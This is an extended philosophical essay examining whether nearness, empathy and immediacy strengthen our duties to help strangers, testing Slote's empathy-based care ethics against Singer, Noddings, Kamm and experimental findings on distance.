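I think this reply succeeds, but accepting it means conceding a good deal to Singer. Individuals would still have a duty to distant strangers whenever their nations fail to do their part, which at present is much of the time. Noddings could still deny that one percentage suits every household and that donors should condemn people who give less, but she couldn't also say that helping isn't up to individuals.

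### People whom no circle reaches

Noddings writes in *Starting at Home* that caring-about is "empty if it does not culminate in caring relations". When relief workers can't get into a besieged town, donors might pay for planes to drop food, and an old man living alone there might find some and eat it. Nobody attends to him, and he will never know who paid for the flights, so no caring relation has come about. By Noddings's test the donors' concern was empty, but the old man would surely disagree, since it fed him.

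In *Caring and Peace Education*, Noddings says that people care first for those closest to them, and that nothing guarantees their caring will extend further. If it does, it usually follows chains of common interest, and she suggests bringing together engineers, musicians or carpenters from countries that might become enemies. Such meetings could do good, but people with no trade, no schooling and no safe way of talking to foreigners have few such links. These people may not be rare, and they are often the ones in the worst trouble.

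Noddings could reply that caring-about need only create conditions in which caring-for *can* flourish, as she says elsewhere in the same passage. Food keeps the old man alive, and someone may reach him later. She could also use a point from 1999. An anthropologist, Jim Gibbs, had persuaded her that the desire to be cared for is universal, although caring itself may not be, and she took this as grounds for treating the caring relation as a basic good. It would then be a good for the old man too, and his lack of one would be something we should try to put right through caring-about, not a reason to exclude him from her concern. Her social policy already takes a similar form, since she holds that *every* child should live in a home with adequate resources and attentive love, presumably including children who have nobody.

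This is her best answer, and it covers most cases, but not all. Suppose the old man is dying, no one can reach him in time, and the planes drop painkillers. They will make his last days less painful, which seems a good enough reason to send them, even though they won't lead to a caring relation or keep one possible.

To agree, Noddings would have to say that relieving his pain matters in itself. She comes close in her 2010 essay, where she says that moral sensitivity should lead us to relieve pain "whatever its cause". She could hold this and still think that caring-for is the better kind of care, and that donors should follow through wherever there is someone to ask. But she could no longer value caring-about only as a means, and in the old man's case she would start, as Singer does, from the badness of suffering.

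## Does nearness matter because of empathy?

Singer starts from the badness of suffering and concludes that a child in a distant famine has as strong a claim on us as a child drowning in front of us. Slote agrees that distance in itself is no reason to do less, but he argues in *The Ethics of Care and Empathy* (2007) that we owe the drowning child more because her plight engages normal human empathy more strongly. On his account, distance seems to matter only because people usually feel less empathy for those far away.

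The proposal would help resolve the difficulty Noddings left for care ethics, because a donor in London could care about a distant refugee, and ignoring the child in the pond would still be worse than ignoring the refugee.

### What Slote takes from Batson

Slote uses "empathy" to mean having another person's feelings aroused in oneself, usually without choosing it, as when seeing somebody in pain is itself painful. Sympathy is feeling sorry for the other person. Someone who watches a boss humiliate a colleague can feel bad for the colleague without feeling humiliated, and so have sympathy without empathy. Noddings had avoided the word "empathy" because she took it to mean putting oneself in someone else's place. Slote replies that psychologists call this projective empathy and also recognise a receptive kind.

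He bases the link between empathy and helping partly on the work of the psychologist C. D. Batson, who surveyed the research in *The Altruism Question* (1991). Batson's "empathy–altruism hypothesis" is that empathy is a crucial factor in whether someone will feel and act altruistically towards a person in distress. Some evidence for this is that people upset by another person's distress very often help, even though they could relieve their own upset by walking away. Batson doesn't think this settles the matter, because people might help for subtler selfish reasons, such as wanting to avoid guilt. He concludes from the studies that genuine altruism is the most plausible explanation.

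Slote concludes from this that empathy sustains real concern for others, and that people care more where they empathise more. Both conclusions are about motives, and neither implies that someone who arouses more empathy has a stronger claim to be helped. Slote has to argue for that separately, and he does so mainly through cases.

### Sight, distance and a man in a clown suit

Peter Unger and Frances Kamm had already drawn opposite conclusions from Singer's pond case. In *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), Unger argues that our reactions to such cases depend on how conspicuous the victim's need is and tell us little about our real obligations. Kamm thinks distance itself explains the reactions and affects the obligations. The usual question, as she puts it in *The new problem of distance in morality* (2012), is whether we have a stronger duty to aid strangers near us "just because they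 are physically near", other things being equal.

The pond and the famine differ in more than distance, so Kamm devised a pair of cases meant to differ only in distance. *Singer vs Kamm on Distance*, a set of online notes on moral psychology, quotes them from her book *Intricate Ethics*. In both, a traveller in a foreign country is the only person who knows that many children are drowning, and she can put $500 into a machine to trigger equipment that will certainly save one of them. In "Near Alone" she is walking past the pond, and in "Far Alone" the children are in a distant part of the country. Kamm thinks the traveller has a strong obligation in Near Alone because the children are near. She tentatively explains this by suggesting that people are permitted to give their own projects more weight than an impartial observer would, but that anyone who uses this permission may also acquire a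 duty to look after what is associated with her, including the area near her means of helping. It is hard to see why this duty should apply to a traveller who is only there for a day.

Slote thinks the right explanation is empathy rather than salience or distance. A drowning child's plight has what he calls immediacy, which engages empathy in a way that dangers we know "only by description" do not. He uses three examples from the dispute between Unger and Kamm to show that empathy fits our reactions better.

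One is Kamm's case of someone with long-distance vision, who can see a person suffering overseas. Kamm thinks she may switch her vision off and give the sufferer no more attention than she gives people she has never seen. The sight, Kamm says, puts "psychological pressure" on her to help but doesn't increase her obligation. Unger would presumably agree about the obligation, though he would attribute the pressure to salience. Slote replies that if she may switch off her vision, she may also just turn her head, which seems wrong to him. He imagines that she could instantly help either the person she sees or another she has only heard about, and says most of us would think it inhumane to turn away from the visible sufferer and coldly help the other.

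Much of this verdict may come from the word "coldly". If she looks away in anguish because the person she can't see asked her first, she doesn't seem inhumane, though she has made the same choice. The example does count against Kamm, since both sufferers may be equally far away and many readers will still feel drawn to the visible one. But the switch is also a problem for Slote, because if seeing people strengthens her obligation, she can owe less by keeping her vision off. He could answer that refusing to look shows a lack of empathy, which is plausible if she knows roughly what she would see. But then what she knows gives her a strong reason to help before she looks.

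Kamm next supposes that the person with long-distance vision sees a group of people in trouble, one of whom wears a clown suit and displays his need much more dramatically than the others. She thinks this should not affect whom one helps. The case is a problem for Unger's account of our reactions, because the clown is the most conspicuous person there. Slote says empathy can explain the case, because a man who waves his arms in a clown suit may seem to be faking, while a quieter person's fear looks genuine and moves us more.

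Slote's explanation implies that the clown has a weaker claim than everyone else, but Kamm's verdict was that he has the same claim. The explanation also fails once it is obvious that the clown really is terrified. When comparing newborn babies with fetuses, Slote says that crying "pulls at our heartstrings" and helps evoke empathy. On his explanation, a man who is plainly frightened and screaming would therefore have a stronger claim than a woman beside him who is equally frightened but silent. Few people would accept his screaming as a reason to save him first.

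In the remaining case, an accident victim is either nearby and visible or some distance away and sending Morse code. Unger thinks we react the same way to both victims and owe them the same. Kamm thinks we react differently because of the distance. Slote agrees that there is a difference but thinks it "more promising" to explain it by empathy. The example can't decide between Kamm and Slote, because the more distant victim is also the one nobody can see. We could test their explanations with a case in which a man is trapped under a collapsed house ten yards from a passer-by, who learns of him only because her radio picks up his code. Kamm would expect her obligation to be strong, and Slote would expect it to be weaker than if she could see him. Kamm seems to be right, since a passer-by who ignored the message would be about as blameworthy as one who ignored a man lying in the road. But Singer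 can explain this without appealing to distance if the passer-by is the only person close enough to dig him out.

### Experiments on distance

Unger, Kamm and Slote all appeal to what people would ordinarily think, but disagree about what that is. The psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann presented such cases to participants in experiments. They noticed that earlier researchers had varied distance along with other factors, such as how effective the help would be, whether the helper had to travel, how salient the need was, and whether helper and victim belonged to the same group.

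Nagel and Waldmann's most direct test of Kamm appeared in 2013, in a series of experiments that *Singer vs Kamm on Distance* describes. Participants read her two cases, Near Alone and Far Alone, and rated how strongly the traveller was obliged to help. They shared Kamm's reaction, though the difference was slight. But the cases also differ in what Nagel and Waldmann call informational directness, meaning how directly the victim's suffering affects the agent. The traveller comes across the children in Near Alone but only knows about them in Far Alone. When directness was held constant, distance had no effect on the ratings, although the experiment had considerable statistical power.

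Kamm's argument depends on distance explaining the difference between her cases, so the finding counts against it. The finding is encouraging for Slote, since directness is close to what he means by perceptual immediacy. But ratings of obligation don't show how much empathy the participants felt. Someone who sees a drowning child is also more certain that the child is real and that her money will help, and this could raise the ratings without any empathy. The difference in ratings was also slight, whereas most people think that ignoring the drowning child is far worse than ignoring an appeal from Oxfam, so directness may explain only a little of why they think so.

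Questionnaires are also hard to use for testing a theory about perception, because the participants only read about the children. Slote similarly says in a footnote that hypothetical examples don't arouse empathy the way actual situations do for the people in them. So an experiment could miss some of the effect he describes. But his own examples are also hypothetical, and he asks readers to trust their reactions to them.

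The online notes point out that the result also affects Singer, if he uses our reactions to near and distant children to show that something morally irrelevant sways us. The result is that distance isn't what sways us. Singer could repair the argument by replacing distance with directness and saying that directness is equally irrelevant. His main principle doesn't depend on distance or directness.

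In *Does Distance Matter?*, Marshall and Wilks (2024) gave 406 adults and five- to nine-year-olds in the United States stories about pairs of strangers who were physically or socially close or far apart, and asked whether the strangers were obliged to help each other. Children of about six were more inclined than older children and adults to say that strangers had such obligations, and less inclined to take physical distance into account. The results for social distance depended on how the experimenters varied it.

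This seems to conflict with Nagel and Waldmann, because the older participants did give some weight to physical distance. But the two findings may be compatible, since someone who hears that two strangers are close together may assume that they can see each other, or that help would be faster and more certain. The age difference is more relevant to Slote. Very young children empathise mainly by a kind of contagion, crying when they hear another child cry. As they grow up, they come to empathise with people they only hear or read about. If judgments of obligation simply followed empathy, we might expect the youngest participants to care most about distance, but they cared least. This is only suggestive, because Marshall and Wilks asked about obligations, and six-year-olds are well past the stage of contagion.

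### The trapped miners

Slote thinks a danger can be immediate even to people who don't see it. Suppose some miners are trapped after a cave-in, and the money that would rescue them could instead buy safety devices that would save more lives in the long run. Charles Fried, in *An Anatomy of Values* (1970), says that society should install the devices and let the miners die, and should even be willing to tell them so face to face. Slote thinks most of us would rescue the miners. Sight can't explain this preference, because the people who decide may have only read about the accident, and distance can't either, because they may be equally far from everyone concerned. He concludes that a danger also has a temporal kind of immediacy when it is happening now.

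He says that someone who chose the devices could not be called compassionate, even if she chose them to save more lives. But he allows that a person could choose them without lacking compassion if they would save ten times as many miners. Temporal immediacy therefore adds weight to the trapped miners' claim but doesn't always outweigh the number of lives saved.

Even this is doubtful. Suppose the miners voted before going underground, when none knew who would be trapped. Each would be safer with the devices, so each would have good reason to vote for them. If the owners always paid for rescues rather than buying the devices, more miners would die over the years, and those who died in later accidents would have been in present danger too. Slote could say that a compassionate person can't think about trapped men this way. He acknowledges that a utilitarian would answer that the rescuer lacks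 benevolence towards everybody else. Readers may also favour the rescue because they suspect, whatever the example stipulates, that the devices could be bought next year and that the trapped men can't wait.

Slote makes a similar claim about one of Unger's cases. A meteor has landed in a crowded area and will explode unless somebody steals a machine and uses it to throw the meteor into an empty canyon. Unger thinks the theft is permissible and that the drama of the case is irrelevant to whether it is. Slote thinks the drama comes from a clear and present danger, which may affect how strong the obligation is. But if the same meteor were certain to explode in ten years and could only be moved today, there would seem to be just as much reason to steal the machine.

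Temporal immediacy also has an implication that Slote doesn't draw. A famine is usually happening now, so the starving child is in present danger just as the miners are, and a donor who reads about her is in the same position as somebody who reads about the cave-in. If the miners have an especially strong claim on people who have never seen them, she has one too. She differs from the child in the pond only in that the donor can't perceive her.

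### My Lai and bombing from the air

Kamm thinks that nearness may strengthen the duty to aid, but that our duty not to harm people is at least as strong when they are far away. Slote disagrees, and compares the American soldiers who shot children and other civilians at My Lai, in Vietnam, with airmen who killed civilians without seeing them. He thinks the shootings horrify us more and that we tend to regard them as morally worse. In his view, a man who can shoot a child in front of him shows a greater lack of empathy than a man who drops a bomb on a village.

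Some people will think the bombing was as bad or worse. Slote suggests they may be thinking of the country that adopted the practice, or of the superiors who ordered it, whereas he is comparing one soldier with one airman. He says Lieutenant Calley, who took part in the massacre, acted on his own. If so, the two men differ in more than what they saw, because the airman was following a policy. A fairer comparison would be between two airmen who carry out the same order, one who can see the village clearly and one who can't see it through cloud. If both know there are children below, it isn't obvious that the second has done less wrong.

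In a footnote, Slote mentions the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's suggestion that what Calley did might be more blameworthy than what the airman did without being morally worse. Slote sees no good reason to accept this, but Lawrence Blum provides one in his review of the book, when he discusses Slote's account of causing harm. Suppose I order someone to harm a third person and tell him not to let me know how or whether he has done it. I have distanced myself from the harm, but I am no less responsible for it. Most people would probably be more horrified by the man who carried out the order. That horror is some evidence of what he is like, but little evidence of which of us had the weaker duty.

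### Family and friends

Slote distinguishes both kinds of immediacy from closeness, which also strengthens empathy. Closeness within a family comes mostly from common roots and doesn't require people to share much of their lives. Someone who thinks of herself as a Sorvino feels a tie to other Sorvinos who are her blood relatives (Slote leaves out adoption and marriage for simplicity). Friends and spouses are close because they share values, activities and a history.

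A woman who learns by letter that her brother abroad was ill last year is close to him, but his illness is not immediate in either sense. The drowning stranger is immediate in both senses but not close to her. Slote therefore has to compare different sources of empathy, and he gives no scale for doing so. He could reasonably say that ordinary moral thinking has no scale either. But ordinary moral thinking does suggest that what people owe their families comes partly from something other than empathy. A father who finds his teenage son impossible to understand, and empathises more easily with a neighbour's boy, still owes more to his son. Slote would say that their common roots make up for this, but a stepfather who promised to bring up the boy would be bound in the same way without common roots.

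### From explaining an intuition to justifying it

Suppose immediacy does explain why people think it worse to ignore the drowning child. Slote says this also justifies their view and undercuts Singer. His argument goes roughly as follows.

1. A plight that someone perceives, or that is happening now, engages normal empathy more strongly than one she knows by description or that lies in the future.
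2. People judge it worse to ignore plights that engage empathy more strongly.
3. Morality centrally involves empathy-based concern for people.
4. So it really is worse to ignore those plights.

Singer could accept (1) and (2), and he would use them to explain why we make a mistake. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Someone who makes one shows that a judgment responds to some factor, adds that the factor is morally irrelevant, and concludes that we have no reason to trust the judgment. So Singer and Slote can both use the same psychological facts, and their dispute depends on whether (3) is true.

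Slote supports (3) by claiming that differences in empathy match common-sense moral distinctions more closely than caring alone could explain. Singer would object that this assumes the distinctions are sound. But Singer also relies on a judgment about a case, that the man at the pond ought to wade in, and it is fair to ask why he may trust that judgment and dismiss the others. Slote's method is respectable if the match is good, so it is worth examining cases where empathy and moral judgment seem not to match.

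*Empathy and Ethics*, a contribution to a symposium on Slote's book, uses the example of tolerance. It is easy to tolerate people whose projects appeal to us, but respect requires us to let others pursue theirs even when we completely fail to empathise with them. Annette Baier, in the same symposium, points out that Slote says little about conflicting sympathies. She wonders whether he thinks we sympathise more with a meat-eater's pleasure in his steak than with the steer's terror in the slaughter shed, since he doesn't say that an ethics of empathy requires vegetarianism. The diner's pleasure is also far more immediate, because he is sitting across the table and the steer died out of sight, but nobody would think that this helps to justify killing the steer.

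Anger is another example. In his reply to the symposium, Slote agrees with Noddings that we often empathise less with people who have harmed or offended us. But if a man who insulted me this morning is drowning this afternoon, I ought to pull him out as promptly as I would anyone else. If I hesitated, my lack of empathy might explain it but wouldn't justify it.

Slote answers most of these cases by basing right and wrong on fully developed empathy, the kind people would have after a favourable upbringing, rather than on what a particular person feels. This also helps with a challenge from Driver, who says in *Caring and Empathy* (2010) that people with autism, which she calls an empathy deficit disorder, can still act in praiseworthy and blameworthy ways. Whatever one thinks of that description, a man who felt no empathy at the pond would still be obliged to go in, and Slote's standard implies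 this. Yet if he goes in because he sees that the child is going to die, he seems to have understood everything that matters.

Critics ask Slote whether people may favour their own race if they empathise with it more. He replies that there is little evidence of a lasting natural bias of this kind, and that society probably teaches much of it. This reply makes it harder for him to defend immediacy, because Blum asks why an impartialist couldn't say the same about distance. Perhaps people learn to feel less for those far away, and a better education would change that. The younger children in Marshall and Wilks's study took less account of distance, which is consistent with this suggestion, although their answers may only show that children think more simply about obligation. Slote could answer that seeing someone suffer will always move people more than hearing about it, however they were brought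 up. That is probably true, but a permanent tendency can still be a bias. For example, people will probably always find it easier to forgive their own faults than other people's.

The argument's remaining point is about character. A man who watches a child drown must suppress a response that almost anyone would have, while a man who throws away a letter from Oxfam only has to avoid thinking hard about it. We have good reason to think worse of the first man. Slote judges actions by the motives they exhibit, so he concludes that the first man also breaks a stronger obligation. But anyone who doesn't already share that theory can think worse of him and still hold that the drowning child and the distant child had equal claims.

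### Live video

Immediacy is also harder to apply now that people can watch distant strangers on their phones. In discussing images of fetuses, Slote says that films, photographs and television give us contact that is "at best, indirect", and less immediate than holding a newborn baby or looking her in the eye. Yet he treats long-distance vision as seeing, and thinks it makes turning away inhumane. Someone with long-distance vision can't hold the person overseas, and that person can't look back at her. A live video call would in one respect be more direct, since both people can see each other. So Slote can't easily say that long-distance vision strengthens someone's obligation but live video doesn't.

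In November 2008 Abraham Biggs, a nineteen-year-old from Florida, took his own life in front of a webcam. Polder-Verkiel (2012), who examines the viewers' responsibility, recounts that Biggs had told members of an online forum what he intended and posted a link to the video. People discussed it on the forum and in the chat beside the video while he lay dying.

Two members of such a forum might both be far away and able to call for help. One opens the link and watches, while the other reads the message, believes it and closes the page. If live video counts as perception, Slote must say that the member who watched has the stronger obligation. But calling for help would take each of them the same effort and do the same good, and the one who closed the page can't reduce his obligation by choosing not to look. Seeing the video matters more if he doubts the message, because it may give him better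 evidence that someone is in danger. Singer would agree that he should act on that evidence.

Slote could say instead that immediacy comes in degrees, and that live video falls somewhere between standing beside a person and reading about him. This is the most natural position for him, and it fits how people respond to pictures. But if obligation depends on the degree of immediacy, a viewer would owe slightly less after turning off the sound. He would also owe more to the victims of a famine he had seen on film than to those of an equally bad one that no camera crew could reach. Viewers quite likely do give more to the famine they have seen, and the victims of the other probably get less food as a result, though they need it just as badly.

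## How much does Slote's theory require us to do for people we never meet?

Slote thinks we owe less to a famine victim we have only read about than to a child drowning in front of us, but we could still owe the famine victim a great deal. In 1999 he had left it to a good person to balance personal and humanitarian caring without a principle, as a mother balances her love for two children.

Slote thinks a principle would hinder a woman in caring for both her family and strangers. He borrows an example from Bernard Williams, in which a man who can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning first asks himself whether morality allows him to choose his wife. Williams says this man has "one thought too many". Slote still allows that there may be a correct principle. A man attacked with a meat cleaver may kill his attacker in self-defence, and we can say afterwards that he was justified without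 expecting him to have consulted his conscience first. In the same way, an observer can use the idea of balance to judge how a woman has treated her family and strangers, even if she never thought about balance herself.

The comparison with two children helps less than it seems to. A mother who loves both equally has a clear proportion to follow, but Slote says that the balance between intimates and humanity is not exact equality, and the example doesn't suggest another proportion. A neglected child will also probably alert his mother by sulking or asking why his sister got new shoes. A distant stranger can't do this, so a woman whose concern for humanity has dwindled to nothing may still feel that her concern is balanced.

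### Can empathy reach people we only read about?

By 2007 Slote was looking to empathy to determine how much we owe strangers relative to people close to us. This seems unpromising, because on his own account empathy is strongest for family, friends and people we can see. In *The Ethics of Care and Empathy*, Slote asks whether any will be left for everybody else. David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher whose work on sympathy Slote largely follows, doubted that love of humanity exists and said that a person's generosity seldom extends beyond his own country. Slote suspects that Hume's view mostly reflects the century he lived in, when people heard little about distant places and could do little to affect them.

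Some political philosophers still use the limits of empathy to argue that duties of justice stop at national borders. Peterson (2015), in *Can One Love the Distant Other?*, denies that these limits rule out commitments to distant people beyond humanitarian aid. Better communications can't fully answer Hume, since many people now know a good deal about a famine and do nothing. Slote also needs to explain how people who know about a famine come to care about it.

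Slote draws on the psychologist Martin Hoffman, whose *Empathy and Moral Development* (2000) describes the stages from a baby's contagious crying to empathy with people one only hears or reads about. A growing child also learns to take another person's point of view deliberately. Later, her empathy can extend beyond what someone feels at the moment. If she sees a man enjoying himself at a party and knows that he has terminal cancer, she may feel sad for him, whether or not he knows it. By adolescence she understands that people belong to groups with shared interests, so she can empathise with groups such as the homeless or an oppressed nation.

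Hoffman thinks children also need inductive discipline, or "induction". Suppose a boy hits his sister. A father who uses induction gets him to imagine how it would feel if someone hit him, rather than threatening him or quoting a rule. The boy then feels bad about what he did. If his parents do this consistently, he comes to associate guilt with harm he has not yet done, even when no adult is watching. Hoffman believes that these associations, which he calls "scripts", give moral rules their power over us.

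Parents and schools can extend induction to people abroad by showing older children books and films about distant tragedies and asking them to imagine the same things happening to their own families. Slote also recommends more student exchanges, in which visitors live with local families, and wants children to get used to thinking about how their own and their government's actions and inactions affect people in other countries.

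The boy who hit his sister feels guilty because he caused her pain, but children watching a film about famine in class didn't cause the famine. The film may well make them sad without making them feel that they would do wrong by ignoring the famine. Slote presumably mentions inactions to address this difference, but that assumes the children have some duty to act. Noddings sees another limit in her essay for *A symposium on Michael Slote's The Ethics of Care and Empathy* (2010). Induction almost certainly depends on the child's attachment to the adult, she says, and a child who dislikes the adult may just sulk. If she is right, even concern for distant strangers has to start from a close relationship.

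Hoffman himself is rather sceptical. At the end of his book he says it is "not natural" to apply induction as broadly as this would require. Slote replies that if Hoffman means society is unlikely to pay for it, then ordinary induction isn't natural either, because mainly middle-class parents rely on it and many poorer parents use threats. This is a fair answer to an objection about money, but Hoffman may have meant that ordinary induction has regular occasions in family life, since brothers and sisters hurt each other every day, whereas a teacher has to invent occasions for thinking about Sudan. That would make the wider kind harder to teach, though not impossible.

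### School fees, a neighbour and a famine

If people can develop empathy for distant groups, Slote can use empathy to define wrongness. For him, an act is wrong if and only if it reflects, exhibits or expresses the agent's lack of fully developed empathic concern for others.

Slote's standard is what people would feel after a favourable upbringing, so feeling nothing is no excuse. An act such as scratching one's head normally shows neither concern nor a lack of it, and is permissible. Concern for one person doesn't excuse an act that shows too little concern for another. In Slote's example, a man leaves an unknown child to drown because his daughter would be disappointed not to find him at home after school. He acts wrongly even though he is thinking of his daughter.

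Suppose a woman on a fixed income has £300 left this month and owes all of it for her son's school fees. A neighbour she hardly knows comes to the door in tears because someone has stolen her purse and she needs £40 tonight for her baby's medicine. The woman also has a letter on her table requesting donations for famine relief.

If the school will wait for the last £40, the woman must give it to her neighbour. She can see the neighbour's distress and it is happening now, so refusing would resemble leaving the child to drown. She may not send the whole £300 to the famine if her son would then lose his place, because Slote says that helping strangers can be wrong when it shows too little concern for one's own children. But she may not ignore famine appeals all her life. Slote assumes that fully developed empathy would lead most people to give something to relieve suffering in poor countries,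 so he calls it wrong to refuse to give anything.

She can probably ignore this month's letter, though. In a footnote, Slote says that someone who gives little on one occasion may not show a lack of concern if she has recently done a lot for other people. He uses this to make sense of an imperfect duty, which leaves people some choice about when and whom to help. He also mentions "compassion fatigue" there, which is close to the exhaustion Noddings described when she looked at her pile of appeals. He is fairly strict about such fatigue in his later reply to the symposium. He says that a young nurse may have an excuse the first time it stops her helping, if nobody had warned her about it, but after that a caring nurse will "budget" her involvement so that it doesn't happen again. This is sensible advice for donors too, but a woman who budgets her concern seems to be relying on something very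 like the principle that Slote said she didn't need.

The criterion is much less helpful the following month, when the woman again has £300 and nobody has robbed her neighbour. She could send the famine agency £5, £50 or more. If there is a decent free school nearby, she might also wonder whether to keep paying her son's school fees of £3,600 a year. Singer would probably tell her to move him. Slote would say that her closeness to the boy strengthens his claims on her, but that doesn't settle whether a slightly better school for him should come before food for someone else's child.

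Slote deliberately leaves the strength of the duty vague. He suspects that people with fully developed empathy would make greater sacrifices than most of us do now, though far smaller ones than Singer demands. He assumes that nobody has to give away most of what they have. He declines to be more precise because we haven't yet made our best efforts to educate empathy, and so don't know how much it could lead us to give.

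This is honest, but it leaves the woman with a standard she can't apply. To judge whether her £10 a month is enough, she would have to know what she would have given if she had been brought up better. Slote regards this kind of difficulty as a merit. He says in the symposium that slaveholders found it hard to see that they were doing wrong, and that a good criterion should help explain this, not imply that anyone can work out the right answer with enough effort. His point about slaveholders is plausible, but we can now say clearly what they did wrong, while even a well-informed observer can't use his theory to say whether £10 is enough.

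### People who don't feel enough

Many adults had nothing like the upbringing that Hoffman recommends, so it may seem unfair to judge them by an empathy they lack. Philosophers generally accept that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Slote answers that his criterion imposes duties to act but no duties to feel. A man who cares very little about suffering in poor countries can still give money to relieve it. If he refuses, his refusal exhibits his lack of concern and is wrong. If he gives a substantial amount, Slote says, the gift does not exhibit that lack, so he has done what he ought to do. Slote points out that people resist Singer's principles too, but we wouldn't say they are unable to follow them merely because they are unwilling.

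This protects the theory from the charge of unfairness, but it makes the word "exhibit" hard to interpret. Suppose the man gives £500 because his firm publishes a list of donors. His gift arguably shows how little the victims matter to him. Slote would presumably deny this, since the man did give, and the obvious reason to offer is that a caring person would have given as much. But then we are judging the man by how much he gave, when Slote's idea was to judge acts by the motives behind them. Slote notices that the example raises questions about how to tell one action from another, but puts them aside.

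Michael Brady raised a similar difficulty about people who try to become more caring. Their efforts seem to show that they aren't caring enough yet, so the criterion might make it wrong to try. Slote replies that such efforts presuppose a lack of empathy without exhibiting it, just as a man can admit that he lacks empathy without exhibiting that lack in the admission. This seems right, and it matters for distant strangers because most people who start giving to them will have less than full empathy.

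### Giving more than duty requires

A few people feel so strongly about distant suffering that they give up every luxury, and much of their comfort, to relieve it. Most of us admire them but don't think we act wrongly by doing less. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory, meaning praiseworthy but beyond duty. Slote compares empathy to driving. He is fully capable of driving a car, though chauffeurs and stunt drivers have more talent for it. Likewise, a person can have fully developed empathy while somebody else has an exceptional gift for it, and only the gifted person's sacrifices go beyond duty. He counts this as an advantage over utilitarianism and the theories of Kant and Aristotle, which he thinks have trouble allowing for such acts.

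Blum also doubts that Slote's theory can allow for acts that go beyond duty. If an act is right when it comes from fully developed empathy, it is unclear why an act that comes from even more empathy should be better. Aristotle thought a virtue lies between too much and too little of something, and Slote agrees that some people care too much, such as a wife who is too attached to her husband in a bad relationship. Blum says Slote doesn't explain how to distinguish her from a donor we admire.

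Slote partly answers this in a footnote, where he assumes that the donor's help doesn't come from a feeling of worthlessness. The wife's devotion may come from such a feeling, in which case it isn't an example of abundant empathy. He also stipulates that the donor meets her obligations to her family and friends. But this doesn't answer Blum's main question. We can explain why a chauffeur's driving is better than most people's because we know what driving is for. If the donor's extra empathy is better because it relieves more suffering, then relieving suffering matters independently of how much empathy anyone has. Singer would agree, and would ask why relieving suffering should stop being a duty at the point where normal people stop feeling empathy.

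### Would a better upbringing make us impartial?

How much Slote's theory requires of us may depend on how people grow up. Blum's suggestion that we might learn to feel less for those far away threatens Slote's defence of immediacy, and it also affects how much we owe. Slote distinguishes the empathy most people now have from fully developed empathy, and he wants schools to use films and exchanges to extend it. But he also argues against Singer that people's empathy is naturally partial, and that a fully empathic person would resist some of Singer's demands. If we don't know how far education could extend empathy, we can't be very confident that it would stop where Slote hopes.

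One girl might grow up caring a hundred times more about her brother than about a child abroad, and another only twice as much. To apply Slote's criterion, we have to decide which girl had the more favourable upbringing. If a favourable upbringing is one that produces the most empathy for the most people, the second girl had it, and her duties may be close to those Singer describes. If it is one that produces decent people, we can't identify it without already knowing how much a decent person does for strangers.

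Slote comes closest to saying how much we must do for strangers in his reply to Driver, another contributor to the symposium, who had said that reason or moral judgment must correct biased empathy. He answers that more empathy can correct the bias. Moral education will probably still leave us preferring our own people, he says, but it may do enough if it also gives us substantial and genuine concern for distant groups. This answers the question only if we already know how much concern is substantial.

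Slote's reply to Baier adds to the difficulty. In *Is Empathy All We Need?* (2010), Baier says she would disagree with Slote less if he proposed, as a criterion of moral progress, how widely people's empathy extends. Slote replies that he does hold this view. A society would then make progress if its members came to care more about foreigners than they used to, and it isn't obvious why that progress should end while they still care more about people they can see.

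Slote's reason is that some partiality is good in itself. Hoffman thinks that no amount of training could remove our bias towards those near and dear to us, and that morality needs something besides empathy because it has to be impartial. Slote suggests that Hoffman got this idea of morality from Kohlberg and the political philosopher John Rawls, and that a person with no partiality towards her family would be morally less than ideal. Slote is surely right about families, since a father who felt no more for his son than for any other boy would be missing something important. But he says the same about partiality towards people we can see. Suppose a woman is as moved by a report of a famine as she would be by a starving child in the room. If she loves her own children no less because of it, probably nobody would think worse of her.

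Slote also has to say which kinds of partiality are acceptable. He doubts that racial bias in empathy is natural and lasting, though Hoffman mentions a study that seemed to show such a bias in children. Slote suggests that it might fade as they mature if society didn't encourage it. The psychologist Nancy Eisenberg told him of some evidence that people are worse at reading the facial expressions of other races, and he suggests that this might partly excuse children but not adults, who know better.

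Slote is less worried than one might expect that such a bias might last. He cites the philosopher Jorge Garcia, who argues that preferring one's own race may be unobjectionable if it involves no hatred of others or indifference to them. Suppose psychologists found that some preference survives even the best upbringing. Suppose also that a donor who hates no one gives £90 to relieve a famine whose victims look like her and £10 to relieve an equally bad one whose victims don't. Most people would call this wrong whatever psychologists found. Slote could agree only if he could show that her empathy was less than fully developed, but in this example it is as developed as anyone's can be.

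Slote accepts some preference for compatriots, though he condemns jingoism. He thinks shared history and traditions may make it easier to empathise with them, and that this may strengthen our obligations to them. He says much the same about people who share a religion. Several things may therefore weaken a donor's obligation to a famine victim in another country: the donor can't see him, isn't related to him, has never been his friend, and belongs to a different nation and perhaps a different faith. Slote thinks substantial concern would remain after all this, but he hasn't shown how much.

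### What could correct our empathy?

In *Empathy and Ethics*, John Cottingham asks why fully developed empathy should have any authority over someone who doesn't feel it. On Slote's criterion, a father who has no wish to help his daughter still acts wrongly if he neglects her, but only because he falls short of the empathy he ought to have. Cottingham asks why he ought to have it. If the answer is that Christ commanded us to love one another, that a caring society is happier, or that the daughter deserves her father's care because he brought her into the world, then empathy is no longer the foundation of morality.

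Slote replies that he never claimed any rational authority for morality, and that he finds it hard to make sense of feelings that "ought to be felt". In his view, empathy is part of our moral concepts, so a psychopath, who feels none, can't fully understand the claim that he has an obligation to his daughter. The claim may still be true, just as claims about redness are true although a blind person can't fully understand them. But a man who neglects his daughter because he is absorbed in a second marriage presumably can make moral judgments, so other people may be able to awaken his concern for her.

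The comparison with colour works fairly well for the daughter, because nearly everyone with moral concepts agrees that she has a claim on her father. It works less well for a famine, because people with normal empathy disagree widely about how much they owe to distant strangers, while people with normal sight agree about which tomatoes are red. Slote suggests in the same reply that those who empathise only with their own group may not have fully developed moral concepts. That would apply to anyone whose generosity really ended at the border, as Hume thought it usually does. But it is odd to say this of someone who fully understands what others mean when they say he ought to give, and argues with them about it.

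Pauer-Studer (2015), in *Moral Sentimentalism and the Normativity of Empathy*, takes a similar objection further. She is responding to Slote's later book, *Moral Sentimentalism* (2010), which bases moral approval on a second layer of empathy. An observer who sees someone act from warm concern for others is warmed by it, and this is how he approves. When he sees indifference, he feels a chill. Pauer-Studer objects that this turns us into judges of other people and neglects the person who has to decide what to do. She also argues that empathy can't be the standard for whether empathy is appropriate.

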